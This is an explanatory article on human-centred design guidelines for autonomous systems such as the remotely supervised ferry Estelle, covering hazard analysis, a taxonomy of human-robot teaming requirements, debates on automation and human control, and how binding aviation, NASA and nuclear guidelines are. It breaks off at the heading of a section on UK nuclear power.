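# Human-centred design guidelines in the safety of autonomous systems: what they ask, how binding they are and how they join hazard analysis

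## What are human-centred design, autonomous systems and hazard analysis?

Human-centred design guidelines are general recommendations for designing machines to suit the people who operate them, maintain them or are near them. They draw on human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system. Developers of self-navigating ships, driverless cars and hospital software that proposes treatments can use these guidelines alongside hazard analysis, the engineering practice of working out in advance how a system could hurt someone.

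The Stockholm ferry MF Estelle shows why a developer might want both. The electric catamaran carries up to 24 passengers on a 700-metre route along an inner-city canal. Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities in remote operations of automated passenger ferries*, call it the world's first commercial autonomous passenger ferry. One operator works on board and starts each crossing. The ferry then raises its ramp, crosses and docks by itself, and the operator can take manual control at any point. The next step is a control centre ashore, where a few people would oversee several ferries, which would save money. For a trial that New Atlas reported in 2024, engineers duplicated the ferry's bridge system in Trondheim, some 600 kilometres away, and ran the ferry from there.

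Moving the operator ashore raises the questions of what that person needs in order to do the job and what could go wrong when nobody on board can fix it.

In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) report an exercise that bears on both. They covered the bridge windows of the ferry Estelle, so the operator had only camera feeds, a chart with laser-scanner data and the thruster controls. They then ran a series of emergencies in which a dummy went overboard, a simulated battery fire sent smoke onto the passenger deck, and the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an obstacle. Three firefighters took part, and researchers played the passengers.

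After the exercise, the operator wanted a bird's-eye view that would pick out people in the water, and separate screens for the automation and the safety systems. Handling the radio, the rescue services and the passengers at once meant "too many external links". Nobody could start the fire-suppression system from shore, and the firefighters had to jump onto a ledge of the hull to open the gate. They estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if the crews were busy with other alarms. One exercise in good weather with one operator can't show how often such problems would arise, but it did reveal problems that wouldn't be visible in a drawing of the ferry.

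### Why people still matter when the machine decides

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that can take decisions free from direct human control. The definition does not depend on whether a crew is aboard. The ferry Estelle is autonomous when it docks itself, even if an operator is standing on the bridge. A ferry with nobody aboard is not autonomous if someone is steering it by joystick from an office.

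Automating a decision rarely removes people from the system. According to The Motorship's *Integrated systems power autonomous ferry rollout*, a centre ashore will monitor and control the four new autonomous ferries on Norway's Lavik–Oppedal route. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF describes three ships that now sail without a chief engineer on board because one chief engineer oversees all three from land.

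Supervisors must also be able to take over, and automation tends to make this harder. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists the familiar problems: operators lose track of the situation, drop out of the control loop and let their manual skills fade. Estelle's operator found the makeshift control room calmer than a drill on deck and thought this helped clear thinking, but warned that a remote emergency could feel "a little like a video game". Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) assume that automation will eventually fail and that a navigator must then act fast. Technicians still have to maintain the ferry, canoeists share the canal with it, and passengers depend on it without operating it.

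### Human-centred design

The usual reference for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) defines human-centred design as an approach to development that aims to make interactive systems more usable by concentrating on how people use them and applying knowledge from human factors and usability research. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and confirmed it as current.

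In human-centred design, a system is "usable" to the extent that specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. The definition specifies users, goals and context because a screen that suits a trained operator in a quiet room may be unusable for a firefighter on a smoky deck.

Six principles follow. Designers should:

- understand the users, their tasks and their surroundings
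- involve users throughout
- let users' evaluations drive the design
- work in repeated rounds
- attend to the whole experience of use
- draw on several disciplines

For Estelle, this would mean letting mariners try a remote station, changing it, and letting them try again. ISO counts maintainers and trainers as users, and asks designers to identify anyone else the system can affect, directly or indirectly, which includes the fire brigade.

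The standard's scope statement excludes detailed treatment of health and safety, which matters a good deal for autonomous systems. A team could follow all six principles conscientiously and produce a control station that operators like without ever considering what happens if the station loses its link during a fire.

### Hazards and hazard analysis

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier drills on the same ferry, in which mariners rescued a floating life vest that stood in for a person. The procedure is for the operator to shut off the thrusters on the casualty's side, so that the thrusters don't injure the person or push them away. In this example, the hazard is a thruster running close to somebody in the water, and the harm is injury or drowning.

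The drills exposed two ways that hazard could arise. In one drill, an operator disengaged the wrong pair of thrusters. A participant said it was "difficult to tell which pods should be disengaged", and the researchers traced the mistake to the design of the controls. An operator working alone also forgot to press the emergency stop while hurrying between bridge and deck, and the position-holding automation restarted the thrusters and drove the vest away. The layout of the controls and the division of work contributed to these failures, but an accident report would miss this if it attributed the first to human error and the second to automation.

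Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards, their causes and the measures that prevent them. For the step "shut off the thrusters", an analyst would ask what happens if the operator does it late, does it on the wrong side, or does it correctly and the automation undoes it. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study) are two structured methods for asking such questions. In a workshop with Estelle's operator, Park and colleagues used a third method, CRIOP, which combines a checklist with scenario analysis. One critical scenario was a fire in the control centre, a danger that did not exist when the operator stood on the ferry.

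### Guidelines, requirements, rules and questions

A guideline is a general recommendation meant for many systems, while a requirement states what one particular system must do, precisely enough to test. Costa and colleagues drew from their exercise the guideline that critical emergency functions should have standardized, tamper-resistant controls that people can work by hand. Nobody can test the ferry Estelle against this guideline, because it doesn't specify which functions are critical, who must be able to work the controls or how quickly the controls must work. A requirement would specify all three, for example: "A firefighter wearing gloves at the boarding gate can release the anchor within 20 seconds, with no power and no link to shore." The figure is invented, but a timed test would show whether the ferry passes. Such a precise requirement may be useless for another ferry, which may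 have a different gate or no anchor.

A fixed rule is a provision that a developer must meet as written unless an authority grants an exception. The operator of the ferry Estelle saw a lifeboat as a last resort that adds little safety in the inner city, where the shore is always closer, and suggested that two ferries working in tandem could rescue each other's passengers. The idea may well be sound, but Costa and colleagues thought it unlikely to win an exemption from the rules, partly because both ferries would then have to be running at all times. Wording alone does not show whether a provision is a fixed rule. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, mark required elements with "shall" in a document that they offer only as guidance.

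A prompt for inquiry is a recommendation that the developer treats as a question about the system at hand, and the answer may be that it does not apply. One example is the advice to give remote operators good camera coverage. In the 2025 drills, participants thought that better video would have let the remote operator act more independently. In the later exercise, the operator ranked cameras as "nice-to-have", provided that a chart overlay already showed where the danger was, and called automatic detection and tracking the "must-have". A developer who treats the advice as a question would ask what the operator has to know and which display shows it best, rather than simply buying more cameras.

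Developers bring the results together in a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition of the term: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For an uncrewed Estelle, the top claim might be that the ferry is acceptably safe with 24 passengers on its canal route. Their pattern splits such a claim into two branches. In the first, the developer argues that it has dealt with the hazardous scenarios inside the conditions for which the ferry was designed. In the second, it argues that the ferry stays safe when it leaves those conditions, whether by plan, as when a person takes control, or by accident. Drills with real operators and firefighters could provide evidence for the claims in both branches, or against them if a drill fails.

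### Two meanings of "human-centred"

Developers use the term "human-centred" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a system is human-centred if it serves a human need. In the wide sense, it is human-centred if the developer has studied the whole work system in which people will use it: the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings.

Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, found the narrow sense in several of the 22 projects they reviewed. Their example is SafeSCAD, which built a neural network to predict how a driver occupied with something else would respond when the car handed back control. The project described its framework as human-centred and involved users in the evaluation. Preston and colleagues do not consider it human-centred, because they think research of this kind concentrates on the algorithm and leaves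 out how the technology will fit into the wider system. That may be a little severe, since involving users in evaluation at least partly meets ISO's principles.

For safety, though, the wide sense covers problems that the narrow one misses. Suppose Estelle's designers gave the remote operator a perfect display. They would have met a real need, but they would not have learned that firefighters rely on a crew who know the ship and that, without the crew, they must get this knowledge from somewhere else. "We are not mariners to a 100 percent," one of the rescuers told Costa and colleagues.

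### Ryan's critique and a reply

Preston and colleagues cite Ryan (2024) for the principle that designers should put humans at the centre, but Ryan wrote to attack that idea. Ryan examined 20 texts that advocate human-centred AI, using the work of the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that "the human" is a recent and changeable notion. The critique concerns human-centred AI, but Ryan adds that it may also apply to human-centred design.

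Ryan's central argument is that advocates of human-centred AI oppose a straw man. They define themselves against a "machine-centred" approach, but people build AI for human purposes, and nobody calls themselves machine-centred. Advocates could answer that some values are more human than others, but they would then need a fixed account of human nature, and people have often used such accounts to rank some people below others. Ryan also finds the call for more human control inconsistent, because advocates trace harmful bias to human data, design and interpretation, then prescribe more human involvement as the cure. Ryan's other two charges are that the label lets companies look ethical with little effort, which Ryan calls "human-washing", and that caring only for humans repeats the outlook behind environmental destruction.

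The straw-man argument is the weakest of these for safety engineering. Xu, who was not answering Ryan, describes a machine-centred period before the Second World War, when organisations relied mainly on operators' skill and training to fit people to machines. Designers began adapting machines to people after the war. "Machine-centred" in this sense describes a way of working, which people can follow without professing it. Whoever laid out Estelle's thruster controls presumably wished the passengers well, but a mariner under pressure still could not tell which thrusters to stop. To fix that, the designer needs to know about the particular people who will use the controls, but does not need a theory of human nature. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) raises a concern similar to Ryan's about how the literature pictures "the human", criticising its individualism among other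 things, but proposes to rework the approach and keep it.

Ryan is partly right about control. Adding a person to a system brings new errors as well as new abilities, as the thruster drills showed. But the person can still help, since an operator may notice a casualty that the sensors miss. The ferry's laser scanner, for example, never detected the floating life vest. Whether human control reduces harm depends on what the person can see and do in the time available, which is a matter for design and testing.

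The criticism that human-centred design neglects the environment applies beyond ferry safety. Defenders reply that environmental damage eventually harms people, so a human-centred approach already covers it. *Position* (2026) objects that environmental risks then count only insofar as they harm people, which can delay their recognition. ISO 9241-210 has a clause on sustainability, but a hazard analysis limited to human injuries will miss environmental damage such as a poisoned canal.

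The charge of human-washing is justified. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make the same complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", which writers use to suggest safety without examining what the human's oversight involves. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, goes further, arguing that all AI involves human thinking somewhere, so we should study whether a given machine enhances, replaces or displaces people's abilities, and whose labour it hides. For example, a ferry company that announces "a human is always in control" has promised very little. An inspector could check its claims if it instead stated how many ferries one operator watches, which alarms reach that operator and how soon the operator can stop the thrusters.

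## What do human-centred guidelines ask of an autonomous system?

Advice on how an autonomous system should work with people is spread across space-agency standards, aviation rules, robot-safety standards and research papers. Anyone who reads only a few of these can miss whole kinds of requirement. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gathered several hundred provisions from such sources and sorted them by type, which also let them look for subjects the sources rarely mention.

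### Building and testing the taxonomy

Mavridou and colleagues started with 72 candidate sources and kept 14, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and ISO, and a deliberately generic guide to human-machine teaming from the research organisation MITRE. Two researchers read each source separately and picked out the provisions about people and robots working together. They agreed on 87% before discussing the rest, and ended up with 361 provisions. The team calls all of these provisions "requirements", although most are general enough to count as guidelines.

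They started with NASA's categories, then widened those that contained few provisions and narrowed those that mixed different things, until all 361 provisions fit. This produced six categories and 21 subcategories, seven of which have no counterpart in the NASA standard.

Five specialists then reviewed the taxonomy: two academics, two people from robotics companies and one from a space agency. They found it coherent and practical but suggested changes. To test the taxonomy further, the researchers collected 823 statements from 19 new sources in six fields, including health care, manufacturing and defence. They dropped 375 that described a machine acting alone or had nothing to do with teamwork. That left 448, of which 412 (92%) fitted one of the 21 subcategories. The other 36 fitted a category but no subcategory; some were about keeping people engaged with a social robot.

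The 92% shows that the subcategories are broad, but not necessarily that they are the right ones. One of them, "system capabilities", took in 78 of the 448. The focus on teamwork also narrows the coverage. The researchers' criteria would probably exclude a provision that protects only a canoeist on the canal, because the canoeist, unlike Estelle's operator, does not work with the ferry.

| Category | What it covers | Original 361 | Later 448 |
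| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information sharing and awareness | What state the machine is in and what it will do next | 56 | 70 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and how people set up and restart the machine | 59 | 62 |
| Communication and decision support | Advice, explanations, alerts and displays | 100 | 131 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Preventing harm and dealing with failures | 61 | 60 |
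| Team performance monitoring | How well the people and the machine are doing | 9 | 21 |
| Team capabilities and authority | What the machine must be able to do, and what people must know or avoid doing | 76 | 104 |

### What the six categories contain

One NASA provision on information sharing requires an autonomous system to show its operator its current state and a projection of its future state, including any expected loss of performance, such as the battery power left for the distance still to travel. The aim is to stop operators from acting on a mistaken understanding of the machine, as they did in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) reports that the warning lights and alarms there failed to convey critical pressure and coolant levels, and that a single-line printer delivered status updates too slowly for real-time decisions.

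The control and coordination category covers how work is divided between the operator and the machine. An FAA provision, for instance, requires the system to indicate which of them should perform a particular operation at a particular time. Without that, the operator may wait for the machine to act while the machine waits for a command. The category also covers restarting. Under an ISO provision, a robot that has stopped because of a failure may resume only after someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. In one of the drills on the ferry Estelle, an automatic restart drove the life vest away.

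Communication and decision support is the largest category. Unlike in information sharing, the machine steers the person towards a choice. A battery reading is information, while an alert advising the operator to turn back is decision support. The specialists pointed out that the distinction can shift, because a reading may suddenly become urgent.

One NASA provision in this category requires a decision aid to notify the operator when a problem is beyond the aid's capability. Without that warning, people may follow bad advice. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, explains that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then favour evidence that confirms it, so a person assigned to catch the system's mistakes may repeat them. Explanations can help, but an operator who must decide in seconds has no time to read them. For such situations, Endsley prefers a display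 that continuously shows what the system perceives, what it is doing and how well it is handling the situation.

The safety category includes a NASA provision that a system exceeding its safety threshold must take protective action, such as an avoidance manoeuvre or a stop, or ask the operator to take control. Operators need time to prepare before taking over, so the FAA recommends that warnings of failure come early enough for the user to adjust. In the later collection, however, 40 of the 60 safety provisions concern the layout of the workspace and other surroundings rather than failure, and 39 of those 40 come from manufacturing, where people work close to robots.

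One performance monitoring requirement, from an aviation conference paper, is that an autonomous teammate monitor what its human teammates do and how well they do it. This is meant to guard against inattentive supervision. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was not paying attention. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, traces the death to two requirements that the designers had not recognised as important. The car did not alert the driver when its vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and it could not detect that the driver was distracted. All five specialists considered monitoring essential but difficult, because it is much easier to measure what people do than what they have understood. A monitor would have to detect boredom as well as overload, since long stretches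 with little to do make people less alert.

The broad category of team capabilities and authority covers both the abilities that make a machine a useful partner and provisions about the people themselves. The FAA recommends that users understand an automated system well enough to monitor it effectively, because a supervisor without that understanding can watch attentively and still miss a problem. Mavridou and colleagues illustrate this category with a person's ability to shut a robot down, yet they list override and shutdown under safety. A developer who uses the taxonomy as a checklist should therefore check both categories.

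### Is there a gap around failure and override?

Four subcategories were almost empty in the later collection.

| Subject | Original 361 | Later 448 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovering from a failure | 11 | 1 |
| Restarting after a stop | 4 | 3 |
| Override and shutdown | 11 | 4 |
| Limits of decision aids | 3 | 0 |

All four subjects concern what happens when normal operation breaks down, and Mavridou and colleagues conclude that there is "a genuine specification gap". The figures support this better for restarting and the limits of decision aids, since provisions on both were scarce in both collections. The support is weaker for failure recovery and override, which each made up about 3% of the original collection and became very rare only in the later one.

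The choice of sources probably explains much of that drop. The original collection included several safety-focused standards from NASA, the FAA and ISO. For the later collection, the researchers searched Google Scholar, a NASA report server and a decade of proceedings from a human-robot interaction conference, which supplied nine papers. Such papers are often about how people get on with a robot that is working properly. The researchers chose these sources for variety and did not aim for complete coverage.

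The low count for failure also depends on how the provisions were counted. Mavridou and colleagues have separate subcategories for a robot that puts itself into a safe mode or preserves a safe state, and these held 15 of the later 448 provisions, so the sources did not ignore failure altogether. The 375 statements that the researchers dropped included descriptions of machines acting alone, so some of them may also have dealt with failure. A low count need not mean neglect, because a single provision that the operator can always stop the machine may achieve as much as ten others.

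The gap around the limits of decision aids is therefore the most convincing, and it is worrying because people readily anchor on a machine's advice. For failure recovery and override, the narrower conclusion is that a developer who draws only on human-robot interaction research will probably find too little. Safety standards and hazard analysis are better sources for these subjects.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

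Most provisions in the taxonomy describe the finished machine. Cummings is more concerned with what developers must find out before they can write such provisions, above all where the AI is brittle, meaning that it fails when a situation differs even slightly from its training data. If developers overestimate the AI, people may unexpectedly have to step in without the time or means to do so. Cummings calls this a "latent functionality gap" and lists fourteen considerations for the requirements stage, which fall roughly into four groups:

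- Brittleness: when, where and how the AI is brittle, which real-world constraints bring this out, what new tasks it creates for people, and when people can compensate for it.
- Division of work: how to weigh the AI's brittleness against people's own biases when assigning functions, whether people and AI should form complementary teams with back-up for critical decisions, and how time pressure affects people's judgement.
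- Understanding and trust: whether and how the AI should be explainable to its actual users, when its reasoning and limits should be transparent and at what cost, how brittleness affects trust and how to repair it, and how to map and communicate what people and the AI can each do competently.
- Conditions of use: what role context plays, whether requirements should state acceptable levels of uncertainty, and whether people could help to detect attacks on the AI without becoming overloaded.

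The attacks can be simple. Cummings cites a case where a little tape on a speed-limit sign caused a Tesla to go 85 miles per hour instead of 35.

The ferry Estelle, whose laser scanner missed the floating life vest, shows what these considerations add. A developer following the taxonomy would make sure the operator could see the scanner's data. A developer following Cummings would first find out what the scanner misses in the water, then work out how else the operator could spot a casualty.

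The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, wrote *Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022) for non-specialists who influence decisions about technology. It contains nine principles:

1. See automation as part of the whole work system, which affects it and which it affects in turn.
2. Expect automation to change people's roles, often in unforeseen ways, and hardly ever to remove them.
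3. State for each task whether the automation will gather information, interpret it, decide or act, and when it may do so without oversight.
4. Accept that people will have to supervise the automation and answer for it, and help them stay aware of its state and of the world around it.
5. Make communication between people and the automation clear and unambiguous.
6. Be explicit about who has authority, responsibility and control for each task.
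7. Make sure that the people who support the automation understand what it is doing and why, so that it doesn't surprise them.
8. Do not assume that people can monitor a system well and intervene effectively if they have little to do for long periods.
9. Recognise that automation can make people's work harder, and that inspecting, calibrating, maintaining and testing it can demand greater reliability from them.

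Several of these overlap with the taxonomy, but the eighth could lead a developer to reject an operator's job altogether. For example, if a remote operator had to watch several ferries through an uneventful night and respond within seconds to a failure, a better display might not make the job workable.

Other demands concern how developers work. In *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), CIEHF calls for systems thinking among those who develop, regulate, buy and use health-care AI. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) argues that existing guidelines for autonomous mining equipment pay too little attention to integrating people and technology, although mines had installed 183 autonomous or semi-autonomous fleets by 2022. It proposes a human-centred design process as the remedy. Cummings wants human factors specialists to take part throughout a system's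 life, and developers to collect users' feedback routinely and repeat tests with people after any meaningful software change. Cummings concedes that the field has yet to define which changes are meaningful.

Endsley wants developers to test people and AI together under realistic conditions before deployment, and again when the AI changes, rather than rely on users' opinions alone, because people are poor judges of their own awareness. She cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they did on objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent.

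### Can high automation go with high human control?

Many of these guidelines assume that a machine can do more while people remain in control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that good design can achieve a high level of both. An influential scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 has only one axis. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so more automation always means less human control.

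Shneiderman illustrates the idea with pain relief in hospital. A simple drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that chose the dose from body sensors would be more automated, but the sensors cannot measure the pain the patient feels. A patient who squeezes a trigger for each dose has a lot of control, with a lockout of 6–10 minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient still squeezes the trigger, while software fits the dose to the patient and the disease, and staff in a control centre oversee hundreds of pumps.

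Shneiderman does not recommend this combination for everything. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano usually want to do it themselves. Too much automation or too much human control can also be dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated flight-control system depended on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the system, and pilots had not been trained to switch to manual override. Two crashes killed 346 people. To limit human control, an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

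The main objection concerns tasks that a person has to take back from the machine. In Shneiderman's most persuasive examples, people and machines do different things, as when a photographer frames the picture and the camera focuses. But someone supervising a self-driving car or ferry may have to take over the task the machine has been doing. Endsley argues that the more automation designers add, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when needed.

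Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, conclude that either a person or the automation should control a task, because anything in between causes trouble. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers hold automation back until it can perform the whole task with perfect reliability, then go straight to full automation. They make an exception for sub-tasks that need little conscious thought or a faster response than people can manage, such as traction control in cars. Until full automation is possible, designers can use the same technology to inform people. For example, instead of using adaptive cruise control to keep a car at a distance from the one ahead, they could use its sensors to show the driver how fast the gap is closing.

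This principle has a drawback, which Young and Stanton acknowledge. They cite models suggesting that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15–30 years. Few real machines could meet a standard of perfect reliability, either. Still, the objection is persuasive where a supervisor must step in quickly, and Shneiderman admitted in 2020 that people lose skills and vigilance as they act less often.

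Shneiderman later made the claim more precise in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) by asking how much control people have, which parts of a task they share with the machine, over what period they exercise control, and how the balance changes as technology matures. For example, NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth choose the destinations and handle equipment failures. These distinctions help explain how high automation and high human control can coexist, but they don't remove the difficulty in an emergency, when someone who has been choosing destinations may suddenly have to steer.

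Experiments on people's sense of agency, their feeling of being in control, give mixed support. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) found across three experiments that higher levels of automation went with a weaker sense of agency. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four kinds of household robot. Compared with a robot they steered themselves, an autonomous robot lowered their sense of agency by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if they had programmed it, and by about 1.9 points if the manufacturer had. The sample was small and young, and nobody used a robot, but the result suggests that people's sense of agency depends on who instructs the robot as well as how much it does alone.

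However, people can feel in control without being able to intervene. Chen and Zhang also found that people felt a stronger sense of agency and took more risks when automation was more reliable. By Endsley's argument, more reliable automation also leaves people less able to take over.

Shneiderman acknowledged that designers lack objective measures of control and automation, which makes the two-axis claim hard to test. Later work has not settled how to apply the framework. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) builds on it but treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem in general, although Shneiderman had placed airbags and pacemakers in that category. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that levels of automation help designers at all. Their doubts support Shneiderman's criticism of the old scale, but not necessarily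 the two axes he proposed to replace it.

Researchers also disagree about whether to think of the machine as a teammate. Shneiderman rejects the idea because it may mislead users about what the machine can do. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo favour it in *Human control of AI systems* (2024). They argue that supervision based on a fixed division of tasks fails when circumstances change, and that control should come from people and machines working together. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) also defends the idea, but stresses that teammates need not have equal authority and that people should be in charge.

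The committee takes five conditions for meaningful control from a NATO working group, and these are more useful to a developer than the term itself. The person must have freedom of choice, be able to affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. In the emergency exercise, Estelle's operator lost the ability to affect the ferry's behaviour, and better cameras would not have restored it.

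## Which guidelines are binding, and on whom?

The provisions that Mavridou and colleagues collected in a single list differ greatly in how binding they are. Some come from US federal regulations, which a manufacturer must follow to get its aircraft approved. Others come from conference papers, and nobody has to follow them. A developer may break the law by treating the whole list as advice, but treating it all as compulsory will mean spending money on provisions that don't suit the system.

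### From law to advice

Law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they have agreed to it. For example, section 25.1322 of the US federal aviation regulations governs cockpit alerts in large aeroplanes, including warnings, which call for an immediate response from the crew, and cautions, which call for immediate awareness and a later response. Both must attract the crew's attention through at least two of sight, hearing and touch, for example with a light and a horn. A manufacturer may not rely on a light alone, even if pilots noticed it every time in tests. To depart from the rule, the manufacturer must obtain an exemption from the FAA or convince the agency that other features of the aircraft make it equally safe.

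On its own, a standard usually binds nobody outside the organisation that issued it. NASA applies its human-system standard to its own programmes, but a contractor has to meet only the parts that its contract includes.

Guidelines that are only advice bind nobody. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, MITRE's generic guide by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, offers developers "a set of adaptable requirements" drawn from a search of the research literature in 2016–17. It also includes an interview method for finding out what the users of a particular system need before developers adapt the requirements.

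Objectives are hard to place in this ranking. An objective sets an aim and lets the developer choose how to meet it, so it prescribes less than a detailed rule and more than general advice. But objectives vary in how binding they are. The EU's AI Act sets a legally binding objective that people must be able to oversee certain systems, while some professional groups publish objectives that are voluntary. A developer therefore needs to know both who can enforce a provision and how much choice it leaves.

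### "Shall", "should" and "may"

In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. NASA uses the words in much the same way, and US regulations often use "must" where a standard would use "shall". If a specification states that an alarm "shall" sound within two seconds, the supplier must meet that limit, but if the word is "should", the supplier can depart from it for a good reason.

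These words rank the provisions within a document, but they don't show whether anyone has to follow it. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim conformity. ISO 9241-210, the standard on human-centred design, contains such requirements, yet a company can lawfully design a control station without consulting it. The company just couldn't claim to conform to the standard.

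| Document | Usual wording | Who has to follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US rule on cockpit alerts | "must" | Manufacturers seeking approval for large aeroplanes |
| NASA's human-system standard | "shall" | NASA's programmes, and contractors whose contracts include it |
| FAA's human factors standard | often "should" | Suppliers to the FAA whose contracts include it |
| MITRE's teaming guide | "shall" | Nobody, until a developer or customer adopts a provision |

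NASA and MITRE both use "shall" in their provisions, but for different purposes. Mavridou and colleagues point out that NASA's provisions are specific and follow the conventions of regulated industries. If a spacecraft contract includes the provision on displaying a system's current and projected state, the contractor must build that display or get NASA's approval to do something else. MITRE's provisions are closer to templates than to orders, because they still need adapting and use "shall" only to match the form that engineers use in specifications.

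The FAA's case is the reverse, because a recommendation worded with "should" can become binding. The agency wrote its human factors standard mainly for equipment it buys for its own staff, such as air traffic control systems. If the FAA's buyers turn the standard's recommendation on early failure warnings into a contract clause requiring at least 30 seconds' notice before a radar display shuts down (an invented figure), the supplier has to comply. The agency's rule on cockpit alerts applies to aircraft that outside companies build, and it is binding without a contract.

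### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The simplest way to make a standard binding is for the customer to include it in a contract that the supplier signs. The contract should identify the edition and list any provisions the customer has changed or left out, or the two sides may later disagree about what the supplier agreed to.

Lawmakers can also write a standard into a regulation. US nuclear regulators did this with IEEE 603, a professional body's engineering standard for reactor safety systems. The wording stays the same, but a licence applicant can no longer choose whether to follow it. A regulation usually refers to a particular edition, so a newer edition may not be binding.

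A regulator may instead make a document binding for a single project. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes certification specifications for aircraft. These are not binding in themselves but become so when EASA includes them among the requirements for approving a particular aircraft type. EASA has warned applicants that it may use its AI guidance in a similar way, by referring to it in a certification review item, which records how the agency and an applicant will handle an unusual feature of a design. A developer who relies only on the guidance's cover page could miss this.

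EU product law sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies write detailed standards to go with them. Once the European Commission has published the reference of such a standard, authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may depart from the standard, but they must then prove with their own evidence that they have met the law. Many will find it cheaper to follow the standard, so it can shape products almost as strongly as a rule would.

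### US nuclear power: record the departure and deal with it

Nuclear regulators in the United States use guidelines that are more binding than advice but less binding than rules. An applicant may depart from one of these guidelines but must disclose the departure.

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required certain applicants to submit control room designs that reflected state-of-the-art human factors principles. This requirement is legally binding, but it does not specify details such as the size of letters on a display. The NRC's staff use two guides to judge such matters. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700; O'Hara and Fleger, 2020) provides detailed guidelines on displays, controls, alarms and other parts of the interface. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, Revision 3; O'Hara, Higgins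 and colleagues, 2012) covers the applicant's whole human factors programme, from lessons learned at earlier plants to the monitoring of operators once the plant is running. The NRC still listed Revision 3 as the latest edition in April 2025.

Neither guide is law. The NRC states in its standard notice for this series that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. NRC staff use the guides to review applications, and the guides affect applicants because staff will base their questions on them.

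The procedure for departures has five steps:

1. The applicant selects the guidelines that apply to its design. A plant with no touch screens can leave out the guidelines on touch screens.
2. It compares the displays, controls and alarms with those guidelines, one by one.
3. It records each departure as a "human engineering discrepancy". Other checks add to the list, for example when operators in a simulator cannot find information that a task requires.
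4. It assesses how much each discrepancy matters, above all for safety. This includes looking at discrepancies together, because several small ones on the same panel can add up to a serious problem.
5. It corrects the discrepancy and checks the new design, or it justifies leaving the design alone, using evidence such as research, tests or a comparison of alternatives.

Suppose a plant adds a screen that shows open valves in green, while its older panels show them in red. A guideline on consistent colour coding applies, so the team records a discrepancy. If one of the valves controls emergency cooling, and operators move between the screen and the panels during an accident, somebody could read an open valve as closed, so the team would have to change the colours. If the screen is in a workshop where nobody sees the old panels or operates a valve, the team might keep the colours and give its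 reasons.

The guideline serves here as a prompt for inquiry, but the applicant must answer the question in writing. In 1982 the NRC added a similar arrangement to its regulations for the Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff follow when they examine an application. The regulation stated that compliance with the plan was not required, but applicants had to identify each difference between their design and the plan's acceptance criteria and explain how their alternative satisfied the regulations.

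An applicant that underestimates a discrepancy in the fourth step can justify a poor design with tidy paperwork, so the reviewer has to examine the assessment as well as check that it exists. The procedure also finds only departures from written guidelines. If the guidelines don't cover how an AI system should show its uncertainty, comparing a design with them won't reveal a failure to show it, although a trial with operators might.

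### UK nuclear power: start from the task

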